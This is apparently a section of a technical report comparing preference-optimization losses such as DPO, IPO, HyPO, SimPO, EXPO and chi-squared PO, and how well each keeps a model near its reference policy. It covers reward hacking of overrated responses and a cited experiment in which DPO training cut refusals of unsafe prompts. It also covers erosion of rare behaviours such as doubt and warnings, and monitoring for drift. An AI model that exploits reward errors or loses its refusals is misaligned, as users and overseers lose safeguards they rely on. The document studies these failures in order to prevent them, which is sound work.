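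## Whether direct preference losses enforce the prior

The penalties calculated so far apply when the training objective contains the KL term. DPO's loss has no such term. It is guaranteed to lead to the same optimum only when the preference data determine the reward of every response, but real data cover a tiny fraction of the responses a model can write.

### A response nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Labelers compared two of them, and the third appears in no preference pair. At β = 0.1, four policies compare as follows:

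| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Decisive | 0.79992 | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Runaway | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.989999 | 0.34 | 1.55 |

The runaway policy cuts the log-probability of the chosen response by 3.69 and that of the rejected response by 12.90. The loss depends only on the difference, 9.21, which β scales to 0.92. For the moderate policy, the log ratios are 0.63 and −2.08, and the scaled difference is 0.27. The runaway policy therefore has a lower DPO loss than the moderate one, although it is about four times as far from the reference model and gives the labelers' favorite once in a hundred answers. The decisive policy has the same 10,000-to-1 chosen-to-rejected ratio as the runaway policy, so their DPO losses are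 equal.

DPO's derivation doesn't rule out the runaway policy, because any policy that gives some probability to all three responses is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective for its own implicit reward. The runaway policy is optimal if the unseen response deserves 0.53 points more than the chosen one, which the labels neither support nor contradict. In RLHF, the reward model has to score the unseen response before policy training begins. If the chosen and rejected responses are still 0.92 apart and the unseen one scores halfway between them, the best policy gives the chosen response 99.5% and the unseen one 0.5%. The score may be wrong, but it stays fixed while the policy trains.

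Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, restate the odds formula for the optimum with the labelers' choices in place of rewards:

π*(y⁺) / π*(y⁻) = [ π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻) ] × (odds that labelers prefer y⁺)^(1/β)

If 71.5% of labelers prefer the chosen response, the odds are 2.51, and their tenth power is about 10,000. The decisive and runaway policies are then both optimal. Kim and colleagues note that such ratios identify the whole distribution, which is true if comparisons link every response to every other, but a single pair links only two responses.

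### When agreement among labelers cancels beta

The same formula has a second weakness when every labeler picks the same response. The odds are then infinite, and so is any positive power of them, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response, whatever the value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and notes that small samples make the problem worse. If each labeler has an 80% chance of picking the favorite, three labelers all pick it about half the time, and with only one label per comparison the data are always unanimous.

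Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when each pair has one label, as in several public datasets, the policies that minimize the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model at any β. According to them, trained models still resemble the reference model because of other constraints on learning, such as early stopping and weight decay. β does affect the speed of training. The gradient from a pair is proportional to σ(−βh), where h is the difference between the two responses' log ratios. This factor falls from 0.5 at h = 0 to 0.01 at βh = 4.6, which corresponds to h = 46 nats when β = 0.1 and 4.6 nats when β = 1. So in a run of fixed length, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, but only because training stops before the model moves further away.

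Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty remains more effective in RLHF than in DPO because reward models underfit. A reward model trained only on unanimous labels should in theory give infinite score gaps, but in practice the gaps are finite, so the KL penalty can still counter them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when labelers agree. The resulting loss for a pair is

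L = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5 nats, and overshooting it raises the loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount. With two responses, a uniform reference and labelers who always prefer the first, DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 at every β, while IPO's optimum is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies, none of them language models, on three responses with one comparison per pair, for 18,000 steps and with ten random seeds. DPO always ended with nearly all probability on the top response, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large.

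IPO restores the role of β but doesn't constrain the unseen response. In the three-response example, its loss is zero whenever the chosen response is about 148 times as likely as the rejected one. The distributions (0.795, 0.005, 0.20) and (0.01, 0.00007, 0.98993) both meet this condition. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar case with infinitely many minimizers in their appendix. Their proof that the solution is unique assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce.

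*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the fixed target also leaves some pairs in the wrong order. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, an IPO policy with zero loss at β = 0.1 still makes the rejected response 148 times as likely as the chosen one. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since a strong enough prior is supposed to outweigh a single label. The problem with DPO is that the prior never outweighs the label, however strong it is.

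### Where the missing probability goes

In the example, nothing determines how much probability the third response gets. In a real network, the shared weights do. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied cases where the preferred response becomes less likely during training, which they call likelihood displacement. Each of their prompts contained a statement and asked for a one-token answer on whether the model agreed. They first trained three models for one epoch to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. These are some of their averages:

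| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to answers with the same meaning. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely. Training with IPO gave similar results, as did skipping the first training stage.

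Razin and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the network. A model scores each token by how well the token's output vector lines up with the current hidden state, and training on a pair moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a simplified example, "Yes" sits at +1 on a line, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, +1. This raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both because the subtraction removes what the two answers have in common, including their negative meaning.

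For longer responses, a high value of a similarity score derived from the hidden states predicts displacement. The score is ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking by this score. On the public UltraFeedback dataset, higher-scoring subsets always produced a larger fall in the log-probability of preferred responses, while low-scoring subsets produced a rise. The edit distance between the two responses was not a useful predictor.

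They then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a classifier ranked refusals above other responses, with a reward model breaking ties. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. Training cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although no pair ranked compliance above refusal. The models wrote these responses themselves, so training on a model's own outputs doesn't by itself prevent the problem.

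Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues add that displacement is probably often benign in ordinary instruction tuning, where DPO has worked well.

An explicit KL term might not have helped much here either. The two-outcome formula gives a minimum average divergence of 0.37 nats for a fall in refusals from 74.4% to 33.4%, so the penalty at β = 0.1 could be as small as 0.04. RLHF would add a reward model that scores refusals above compliance on those prompts, so the policy would gain no reward by refusing less.

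Ren and Sutherland (2024) identified a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the one the model is already most confident in. This happens because a gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one, a step of size 1 on their scores changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens become less likely even though no labeler rejected them.

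While the chosen and rejected responses still share text, the upward push on the chosen tokens offsets the downward push on the rejected ones. Once the responses diverge, only the downward push acts on the rejected text, and it can also affect other text through shared weights.

In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but the push against the rejected response remains disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that downward pushes make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and proposes an optimizer that accounts for curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, an online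 reinforcement learning method, and defines a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

A falling probability for the chosen response doesn't prove failure, though. The log ratio averaged over the reference model's samples equals minus the forward KL, so it starts at zero and can't rise above it. Some researchers have concluded from this that DPO must make chosen responses less likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) objects that this treats chosen responses as typical samples. Usually both responses come from the reference model and the chosen one is the better of the two, so its average log ratio can rise if the rejected one's falls at least as much.

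Song and colleagues also show when a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is useful. They simulated 100 responses, each with 16 features that determined its reward, and compared only the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best response more likely while making the preferred responses in the data less likely. When they removed the features, so that one response carried no information about another, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how the network generalizes, which the KL prior doesn't describe.

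### Online and offline coverage

An offline method trains on a fixed set of responses, while an online method also samples from the current policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO, which are offline, need "global coverage", meaning that no policy gives any response more than C times the probability the reference model gives it, for some constant C. A reference model that gives every response a probability of at least 1/C would satisfy this, but C would be enormous for all but very short responses. Online RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

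The counterexample for DPO needs only a small reward error. Suppose the reference model produces only two of three possible responses, and DPO's implicit reward for each of those two is 0.01 below the true value. At β = 0.1, each probability is then e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of what it should be. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference model never produces, so the reverse KL is infinite. A real network never assigns a response exactly zero probability, so its divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

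If the learned reward in RLHF always lies between −R and R, the optimal policy can gain at most 2R in average reward over the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model can't exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 20 nats, which is loose because 13.6 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million behavior almost universal. DPO has no corresponding limit on the divergence.

Several caveats make the result less one-sided. Song and colleagues' theorem assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, and they acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way with an unbounded reward model. They also acknowledge that a policy with limited KL can still have an exponentially large density ratio on some responses. Chi-squared preference optimization addresses this problem by changing the divergence.

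They propose a hybrid called HyPO, which adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss. The samples need no labels and no reward model. In the three-response example, any positive coefficient on this penalty is enough to rank the decisive policy above the runaway one. On a summarization task with three random seeds, Song and colleagues found:

| Model size | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Reverse KL, in nats |
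|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so DPO's divergence exceeded one nat per token for the larger model. HyPO still had a lower win rate than standard online reinforcement learning, which suggests that online training contributes something besides coverage.

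### Losses without a reference model

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drop the reference model altogether. Raheja and Pochhi give SimPO's loss as

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. A reference model that gave every response the same probability would cancel out of the DPO loss. So for two responses of equal length n, SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference, a coefficient of β/n and an added margin.

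A uniform reference is a strange prior because it makes a model that writes random tokens the most plausible one. Over N possible responses, the reverse KL from it is log N minus the policy's entropy, so a polite refusal and gibberish of the same length start out equally likely. The prior also doesn't reflect what the model did before preference training. DPO measures progress on a pair relative to the reference model's odds, whereas SimPO measures it relative to even odds, so SimPO puts the most weight on pairs where the starting model strongly favored the rejected response.

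When responses differ in length, no fixed reference reproduces SimPO. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) instead expresses SimPO through a prior that includes the current policy raised to the power 1 − 1/|y|, where |y| is the response length in tokens. For a 200-token response the power is 0.995, so the "prior" is almost the policy itself and changes with it. The paper's derivation of the optimal policy treats the prior as fixed, so this formulation is more a way to classify losses than an explanation of what restrains the model.

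Something other than the preference loss has to restrain the policy. A SimPO run starts from the imitation-trained model and stays near it mainly because the learning rate is small and training is short. ORPO adds an imitation loss, −log π(y⁺), which would be 4.6 for the runaway policy and 0.29 for the moderate one. This keeps the chosen response's probability from collapsing, but the loss is lowest when that probability is 1, so it would also push the unseen response's probability from 0.20 toward zero.

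Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, deliberately combine the two ingredients by training a small agent to imitate a larger one and adding a reference-free preference loss on its actions. They prove that the preference loss alone determines the optimal scores only up to an arbitrary constant. In their tests, the combination beat both imitation alone and a version that used the larger model as a reference, so a well-chosen imitation term can be a workable anchor.

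### Preserving what the reference model does well

With complete data, DPO reaches the tilted optimum, but Hu and colleagues argue that even this optimum has undesirable properties. They propose two criteria for a preference loss. Preservation requires training to leave the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference model is already ideal, while improving it on others. Interpolation requires the policy to move from the ideal policy to the reference model as the penalty coefficient rises from its lowest to its highest value.

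Suppose two-thirds of labelers prefer response A to response B, and the reference model already gives A twice the probability of B. By the formula of Kim and colleagues, DPO's optimum makes A four times as likely as B at β = 1 and 2,048 times as likely at β = 0.1. Hu and colleagues prove that if any loss in a broad family, which includes DPO and IPO, improves the policy where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse where the reference model is ideal. None of these losses meets the interpolation criterion either. As β approaches zero, DPO and IPO put all probability on the single best response.

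Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's goal. Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities match the labelers' choices. If two-thirds of labelers prefer A to B, the policy should be twice as likely to produce A. This policy is proportional to exp(r), the tilted optimum for a uniform reference at β = 1. It suits a developer who wants the model to reflect the spread of opinion, but a developer who wants the best answer might be happy with odds of 2,048 to 1. The ideal is also doubtful for open-ended text. If there is one good response and 10,000 poor ones, each with a reward 5 points lower, the ideal policy produces the good response 1.5% of the time.

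Their alternative, EXPO, has two versions. The first adds an explicit penalty:

L = log( 1 + π(y⁻)/π(y⁺) ) + λ · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The first term is the DPO loss with a uniform reference and β = 1. The second is the forward KL, which a developer can estimate from the reference model's samples without labels. In the three-response example with λ = 0.1, the best policy is (0.770, 0.030, 0.200), which leaves the unseen response's probability unchanged. This works only if the samples for the penalty include the unseen response. If the developer reuses the two responses in the pair, the penalty no longer protects it.

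The second version fits the policy's share, π(y⁺) / ( π(y⁺) + π(y⁻) ), to a weighted average of the reference model's share and the label. Like DPO, it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it places no limit on the unseen response. The first version is therefore the better choice for a developer worried about coverage.

The preservation guarantee concerns the true distribution of preferences, which a small dataset may not resemble. If the labelers had been indifferent, the reference model's probabilities of 0.40 and 0.40 would have been ideal, yet a single label moved them to 0.77 and 0.03. In simulations with known preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO recovered those values at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO converged on one response. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two real datasets, and both versions of EXPO had higher win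 rates than DPO and IPO. Win rates don't measure whether a model kept its good behavior on particular prompts, so the evidence for preservation comes from the theory and the simulations.

### What to log during training

DPO runs usually report the loss, the margin between implicit rewards and the share of pairs in the right order. All three can look excellent while the policy drifts. For the moderate and runaway policies, the useful and misleading quantities are:

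| Quantity | Moderate | Runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit reward margin | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Log ratio of the chosen response | 0.63 | −3.69 |
| Log ratio of the rejected response | −2.08 | −12.90 |
| Reverse KL, from the policy's samples | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| Forward KL, from the reference model's samples | 0.58 | 6.3 |

Monitoring the two log ratios takes no extra computation, since the loss already uses them. If both fall while the margin grows, the model is moving probability away from the responses in the data, and someone should read fresh samples to see where it went. Developers should also count value-relevant behavior in those samples, because the refusal experiment shows that a drop in refusals can produce only a small divergence. To detect squeezing, one can track the probability of the most likely next token at points along the rejected responses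 and watch for a steady climb toward 1.

Estimating either KL requires samples that the preference dataset doesn't contain. The reverse KL requires new responses from the policy at each check, on harmless prompts as well as those in the dataset. For the forward KL, a developer can sample one set of responses from the reference model before training and score that same set at each check.

The most direct test of whether the penalty binds is to train twice with different values of β and compare the final reverse KL. If doubling β hardly changes it, the learning rate and training length are setting the distance from the reference model. Continuing one run for several more epochs also helps. Song and colleagues did this for five epochs on the summarization task and found that HyPO limited drift from the reference model better than DPO did.

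## Choosing the divergence

Training twice with different values of β tests whether a penalty restrains the policy at all, but the divergence determines which changes it restrains. Reverse KL is one of several ways to turn density ratios into a penalty. These penalties treat rare responses so differently that the same reward error can determine most of a policy's answers under one divergence and barely affect them under another.

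### The optimum under an f-divergence

The usual candidates belong to one family, the f-divergences. Write z for the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), and pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence is the average of f(z) over the reference model's responses:

D_f( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

For the policy that maximizes average reward minus β · D_f, the condition found earlier for reverse KL carries over. With f′ as the slope of f, r(y) − β f′(z) has the same value, τ, for every response that keeps any probability. Solving for z gives

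π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − τ)/β )

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove that this optimum is unique if f is strictly convex and the reference model gives every response some probability. They also cover functions whose slope stays finite at z = 0. With these, a response whose reward is low enough ends up with a probability of exactly zero.

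| Penalty | f(z) | Density ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | z log z | exp(r/β) / Z |
| Forward KL | −log z | β / (τ − r) |
| Chi-squared | (z − 1)² / 2 | 1 + (r − τ)/β, or 0 if that is negative |

The reverse-KL row gives the exponential tilt derived earlier. All three functions have the same curvature at z = 1, so a given β penalizes small changes equally under each. Some definitions of chi-squared, including Latham and Moharrami's, omit the ½, which doubles the penalty at a given β.

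### The prior over models behind each penalty

As before, a penalty of weight λ ranks policies in proportion to exp(−λD). For forward KL with weight a, the part that depends on π is

exp( a Σ π_ref(y) log π(y) ) = Π π(y)^(a · π_ref(y))

This is a Dirichlet density, the standard prior for unknown probabilities, with a · π_ref(y) pseudo-counts for each response on top of a flat prior. It is also the likelihood of π given a sample of size a whose proportions exactly match the reference model's. If a is 10 and the reference model refuses 20% of the time, the penalty has the same effect as adding two imaginary refusals and eight imaginary compliant answers to the data. If a developer then adds ten real demonstrations of refusing and fits everything by maximum likelihood, the policy refuses 12 times in 20. With a hundred demonstrations instead of ten, it refuses 93% of the time.

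Expressing a coefficient as reference samples per comparison helps in judging it, even though comparisons carry less information than demonstrations. EXPO's first version, with λ = 0.1 and a loss averaged over pairs, adds the equivalent of a tenth of a reference sample for every comparison.

Reverse KL swaps the roles of π and π_ref. The probability that λ draws from the reference model come out in the proportions of π is roughly exp(−λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )), ignoring factors that change much more slowly with λ. Statisticians call this an entropic prior because, with a uniform reference, it favors policies with high entropy. A policy that drops a behavior the reference model shows 1% of the time is almost as plausible as the reference model when λ is 10, because ten draws from the reference model lack that behavior with probability 0.90. The same policy has zero plausibility under the Dirichlet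 prior, since it could never have produced the missing behavior.

For chi-squared, the ranking is

exp( −(λ/2) Σ ( π(y) − π_ref(y) )² / π_ref(y) )

Each response's probability has a bell curve centered on its reference value, with variance π_ref(y)/λ, restricted to valid distributions, where probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. At λ = 1, the curve for a response with reference probability 0.0001 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a policy that gives this response a probability of 69% puts it 69 standard deviations above its reference value.

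A developer can also forbid density ratios above some cap C. In terms of f, the penalty is zero up to C and infinite beyond it, and the prior is flat over policies that obey the cap. The optimal policy gives responses C times their reference probability, starting with the highest-reward ones, until the total probability reaches 1. This is the rule of the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented in 2016. It picks at random from the top fraction 1/C of the reference distribution, ranked by score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the post announcing the work, motivates it with an agent told to make money on the stock market that disregards whether it causes a crash.

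The cap limits average harm even when the reward's errors are unknown. No response becomes more than C times as likely as under the reference model, so if a harm can't be negative, its average is at most C times its average under that model. Sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward satisfies the same cap, with C = n. But if the reference model does something catastrophic once in a million responses, a cap of 1,000 still allows it once in a thousand.

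### One overrated response

Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.0001. The reward model mistakenly scores it 10 and scores everything else 0. With β = 1, the table's formulas give:

| Penalty | Final probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 90% |
| Reverse KL | 69% |
| Chi-squared | 0.11% |
| Density ratio capped at 10 | 0.10% |

Under reverse KL, the odds start at about 1 to 10,000 and are multiplied by e^10, about 22,000. Under chi-squared, τ is the average reward under the reference model, 0.001, so the density ratio is 1 + 10 − 0.001, about 11. If the error were 20 points instead of 10, reverse KL would give the response a probability of 99.998% and chi-squared would give it 0.21%. The capped policy would not change, because it depends only on the ranking of responses.

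A developer could hold the response to 0.11% under reverse KL by raising β to 4.2, but that would also limit ordinary improvements. For example, if a response has a reference probability of 20% and a deserved advantage of 1 point, reverse KL raises that probability to 40% at β = 1 but only to 24% at β = 4.2. Chi-squared raises it to 36% at β = 1. So at the same β, chi-squared allows moderate shifts nearly as large as those under reverse KL, but almost prevents extreme ones.

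Forward KL does worst because it depends almost not at all on how rare a response was to begin with. The overrated response gets 90% whether it starts at one in ten thousand or one in a trillion, because the penalty comes entirely from the probability that other responses lose. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this with a bell-shaped reference distribution and a policy that puts 5% of its outputs in a new cluster six standard deviations away. The cluster adds about 0.7 nats to the reverse KL, and this amount grows with the square of the distance. It adds only about 0.05 nats to the forward KL at any distance. When the policy had also shifted harmlessly by two standard deviations, 2,048 samples were enough to detect the cluster easily with reverse KL but not reliably with forward KL. Developers who monitor only the forward KL could therefore miss an invented behavior.

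A chi-squared penalty also blocks the construction in the theorem by Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier example, the policy gained 10 points of false reward with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared penalty for the same change is about 50 million. More generally, the gain in average reward is at most the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model times √(2D), where D is the chi-squared divergence. This protection fails if the reward's tails are heavy enough to make its variance infinite.

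None of these formulas contains the true value of the response. If the score of 10 is correct, perhaps because the response warns someone about a dangerous drug interaction, chi-squared still lets the policy give that warning only about once in 900 answers. The reward advantage would have to be about 6,900 points for the policy to give it 69% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) makes a milder criticism of reverse KL, which is that in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, the penalty leads training to neglect rare but correct lines of reasoning. A developer who chooses chi-squared has to get rare good behavior into the policy some other way, for instance by first teaching it to the reference model.

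### Removing behavior the reference model already has

A penalty that resists new behavior may do little to protect existing behavior. These are the smallest penalties for some of the changes considered earlier, computed with two outcomes:

| Change in probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 48.5 |
| 0.000001 to 0.99 | 4.61 | 13.6 | 490,000 |
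| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 to 0 | Infinite | 0.010 | 0.0051 |

Of the three divergences, chi-squared restrains the last two changes the least. In the earlier example, a 61% preference for confident answers cut a model's admissions of doubt from 1% of answers to one in 10,000 under reverse KL at β = 0.1. Under forward KL, the rate would fall only to about one in 560. Under chi-squared, even a 53% preference would eliminate the admissions entirely.

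This matters for value-relevant changes because refusals, warnings and reports of problems are often rare behaviors. A developer worried about unusual reward errors has reason to use chi-squared, while one worried about losing these behaviors has reason to use forward KL, provided the reference samples include the prompts where they appear. A developer can also add the two terms together. With both at full strength, the overrated response ends at 0.10%, and the policy still admits doubt in 0.21% of its answers. These figures are calculated from two toy cases and are not evidence from a trained model.

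### From f-DPO to chi-squared preference optimization

The general optimum also gives a family of direct preference losses. Since r(y) equals β f′(z) plus a constant, one can put β f′(z) into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the reward:

L = −log σ( β f′(z⁺) − β f′(z⁻) )

With reverse KL this is DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced the family under the name f-DPO and found that reverse KL usually gave the best alignment performance but reduced the diversity of responses. Other divergences gave up some alignment performance for more diversity. The paper left total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, for later work. In the example above, total variation would give the overrated response 100% of the probability, because each unit of probability moved to it gains 10 points of reward and adds only 1 to the penalty.

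Chi-squared doesn't fit the recipe directly. It can cut a response to exactly zero, and from a probability of zero one can't recover how low the reward was. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, solve this by adding a KL term, which keeps every probability positive. The mixed function is f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z, and its slope is

φ(z) = z + log z

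Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) is DPO with φ(z) in place of log z, and it also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. In the overrated-response example, the mixed penalty gives 0.09%. For a model that admits doubt 1% of the time, the KL term preserves a little of that behavior, in about one answer in 3,700.

The additional z matters when a response becomes much more likely than before. Suppose DPO moves 99% of the probability onto an unseen response that started at 0.0001, and every other response falls to about a hundredth of its former probability. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward gap between the unseen response and the rest is only 1.4, which is believable. Under χPO, the same policy would imply a gap of 991, so we can rule it out in advance if true rewards lie in a known range R. Huang and colleagues show that the optimal density ratio under the mixed penalty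 grows at most in proportion to 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that expression is 11, compared with the earlier limit of 22,000 under KL.

### What the coverage guarantee promises

Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference model covers a policy π by its average density ratio:

C(π) = E[ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ] = 1 + 2 · D, with y drawn from π and D the chi-squared divergence

C is 2 for a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.5, and 10,000 if that probability is 0.0001. With high probability, and with suitable β, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy is at most of order √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs. This single-policy guarantee depends only on the coverage of that comparison policy, while DPO's guarantees depend on the global coverage described earlier.

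The proof uses the chi-squared divergence, D, to bound the errors of the learned reward. The reward's average error on a policy's responses is at most about its typical error on reference responses times √(1 + D). Subtracting a chi-squared penalty therefore offsets the reward error the policy might be exploiting. KL grows too slowly with the density ratio to do this. The bound requires 5,000 times as many preference pairs to compete with the policy that needs C = 10,000 as with the one that needs C = 2, so it guarantees little about rare good responses.

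The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the Bradley-Terry model holds, the network can represent the optimum, and implicit rewards stay bounded. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C, which is unknown. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every comparison policy at once, but makes the bound's dependence on C worse. Unlike a fixed β, this choice weakens the penalty as data accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee of this kind if preferences can be cyclic.

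Their main example has four responses. A safe response has probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of preference pairs, and one has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. With 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then can't tell which rare response is valuable and may guess wrong. If it does, at β = 0.05, DPO's policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while χPO's gives the safe response 99% of the time. DPO has also made the safe response, the best one in its data, far less likely, much as in the displacement experiments.

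DPO could avoid this with β above 1/(2 log n), which is 0.07 here. But that threshold falls so slowly as data accumulate that DPO stays biased toward the reference model, and Huang and colleagues show that DPO converges exponentially more slowly than χPO.

### Why an added supervised term falls short

A common remedy for DPO's drift is to add a term that rewards the policy for imitating responses from the reference model. Maximizing this term minimizes the forward KL, because KL( π_ref ‖ π ) equals a constant minus the average of log π(y) over reference samples. Earlier theoretical work justified the term as a form of pessimism, which optimizes the policy for the worst reward function consistent with the data.

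Huang and colleagues show that the justification depends on the order of two choices. In the pessimistic version, the learner picks a policy and then an adversary picks the reward function. The best policy in the four-response example is to give the safe response, which earns ½ under either reward function. The practical version of DPO with a supervised term reverses the order, first selecting a reward function and then returning the optimal policy for it. The two orders are equivalent when the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any blend of two candidates is also a candidate. The set of reward functions that a neural network can represent is not generally convex.

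In the example, the two candidate reward functions fit the data equally well. Their optimal policies are the same except that the probabilities of the two rare responses are swapped. The reference model gives those responses equal probability, so the imitation term has the same value for both policies and can't distinguish between them at any weight. Forward KL preserves what the reference model already does, as expected from the Dirichlet prior, but it doesn't prevent the policy from raising the probability of a response that nobody has compared.

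### The summarization results

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
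| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a very small β. The comparison somewhat favors χPO, because at equal β it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and its policies did stay closer to the reference model. A developer who tunes DPO carefully might gain little from χPO on this task. The case for χPO is stronger when a developer can't measure true quality often enough to know when to stop training. The experiment didn't test whether χPO preserved the model's rarer good behaviors, which the cost table gives reason to check.

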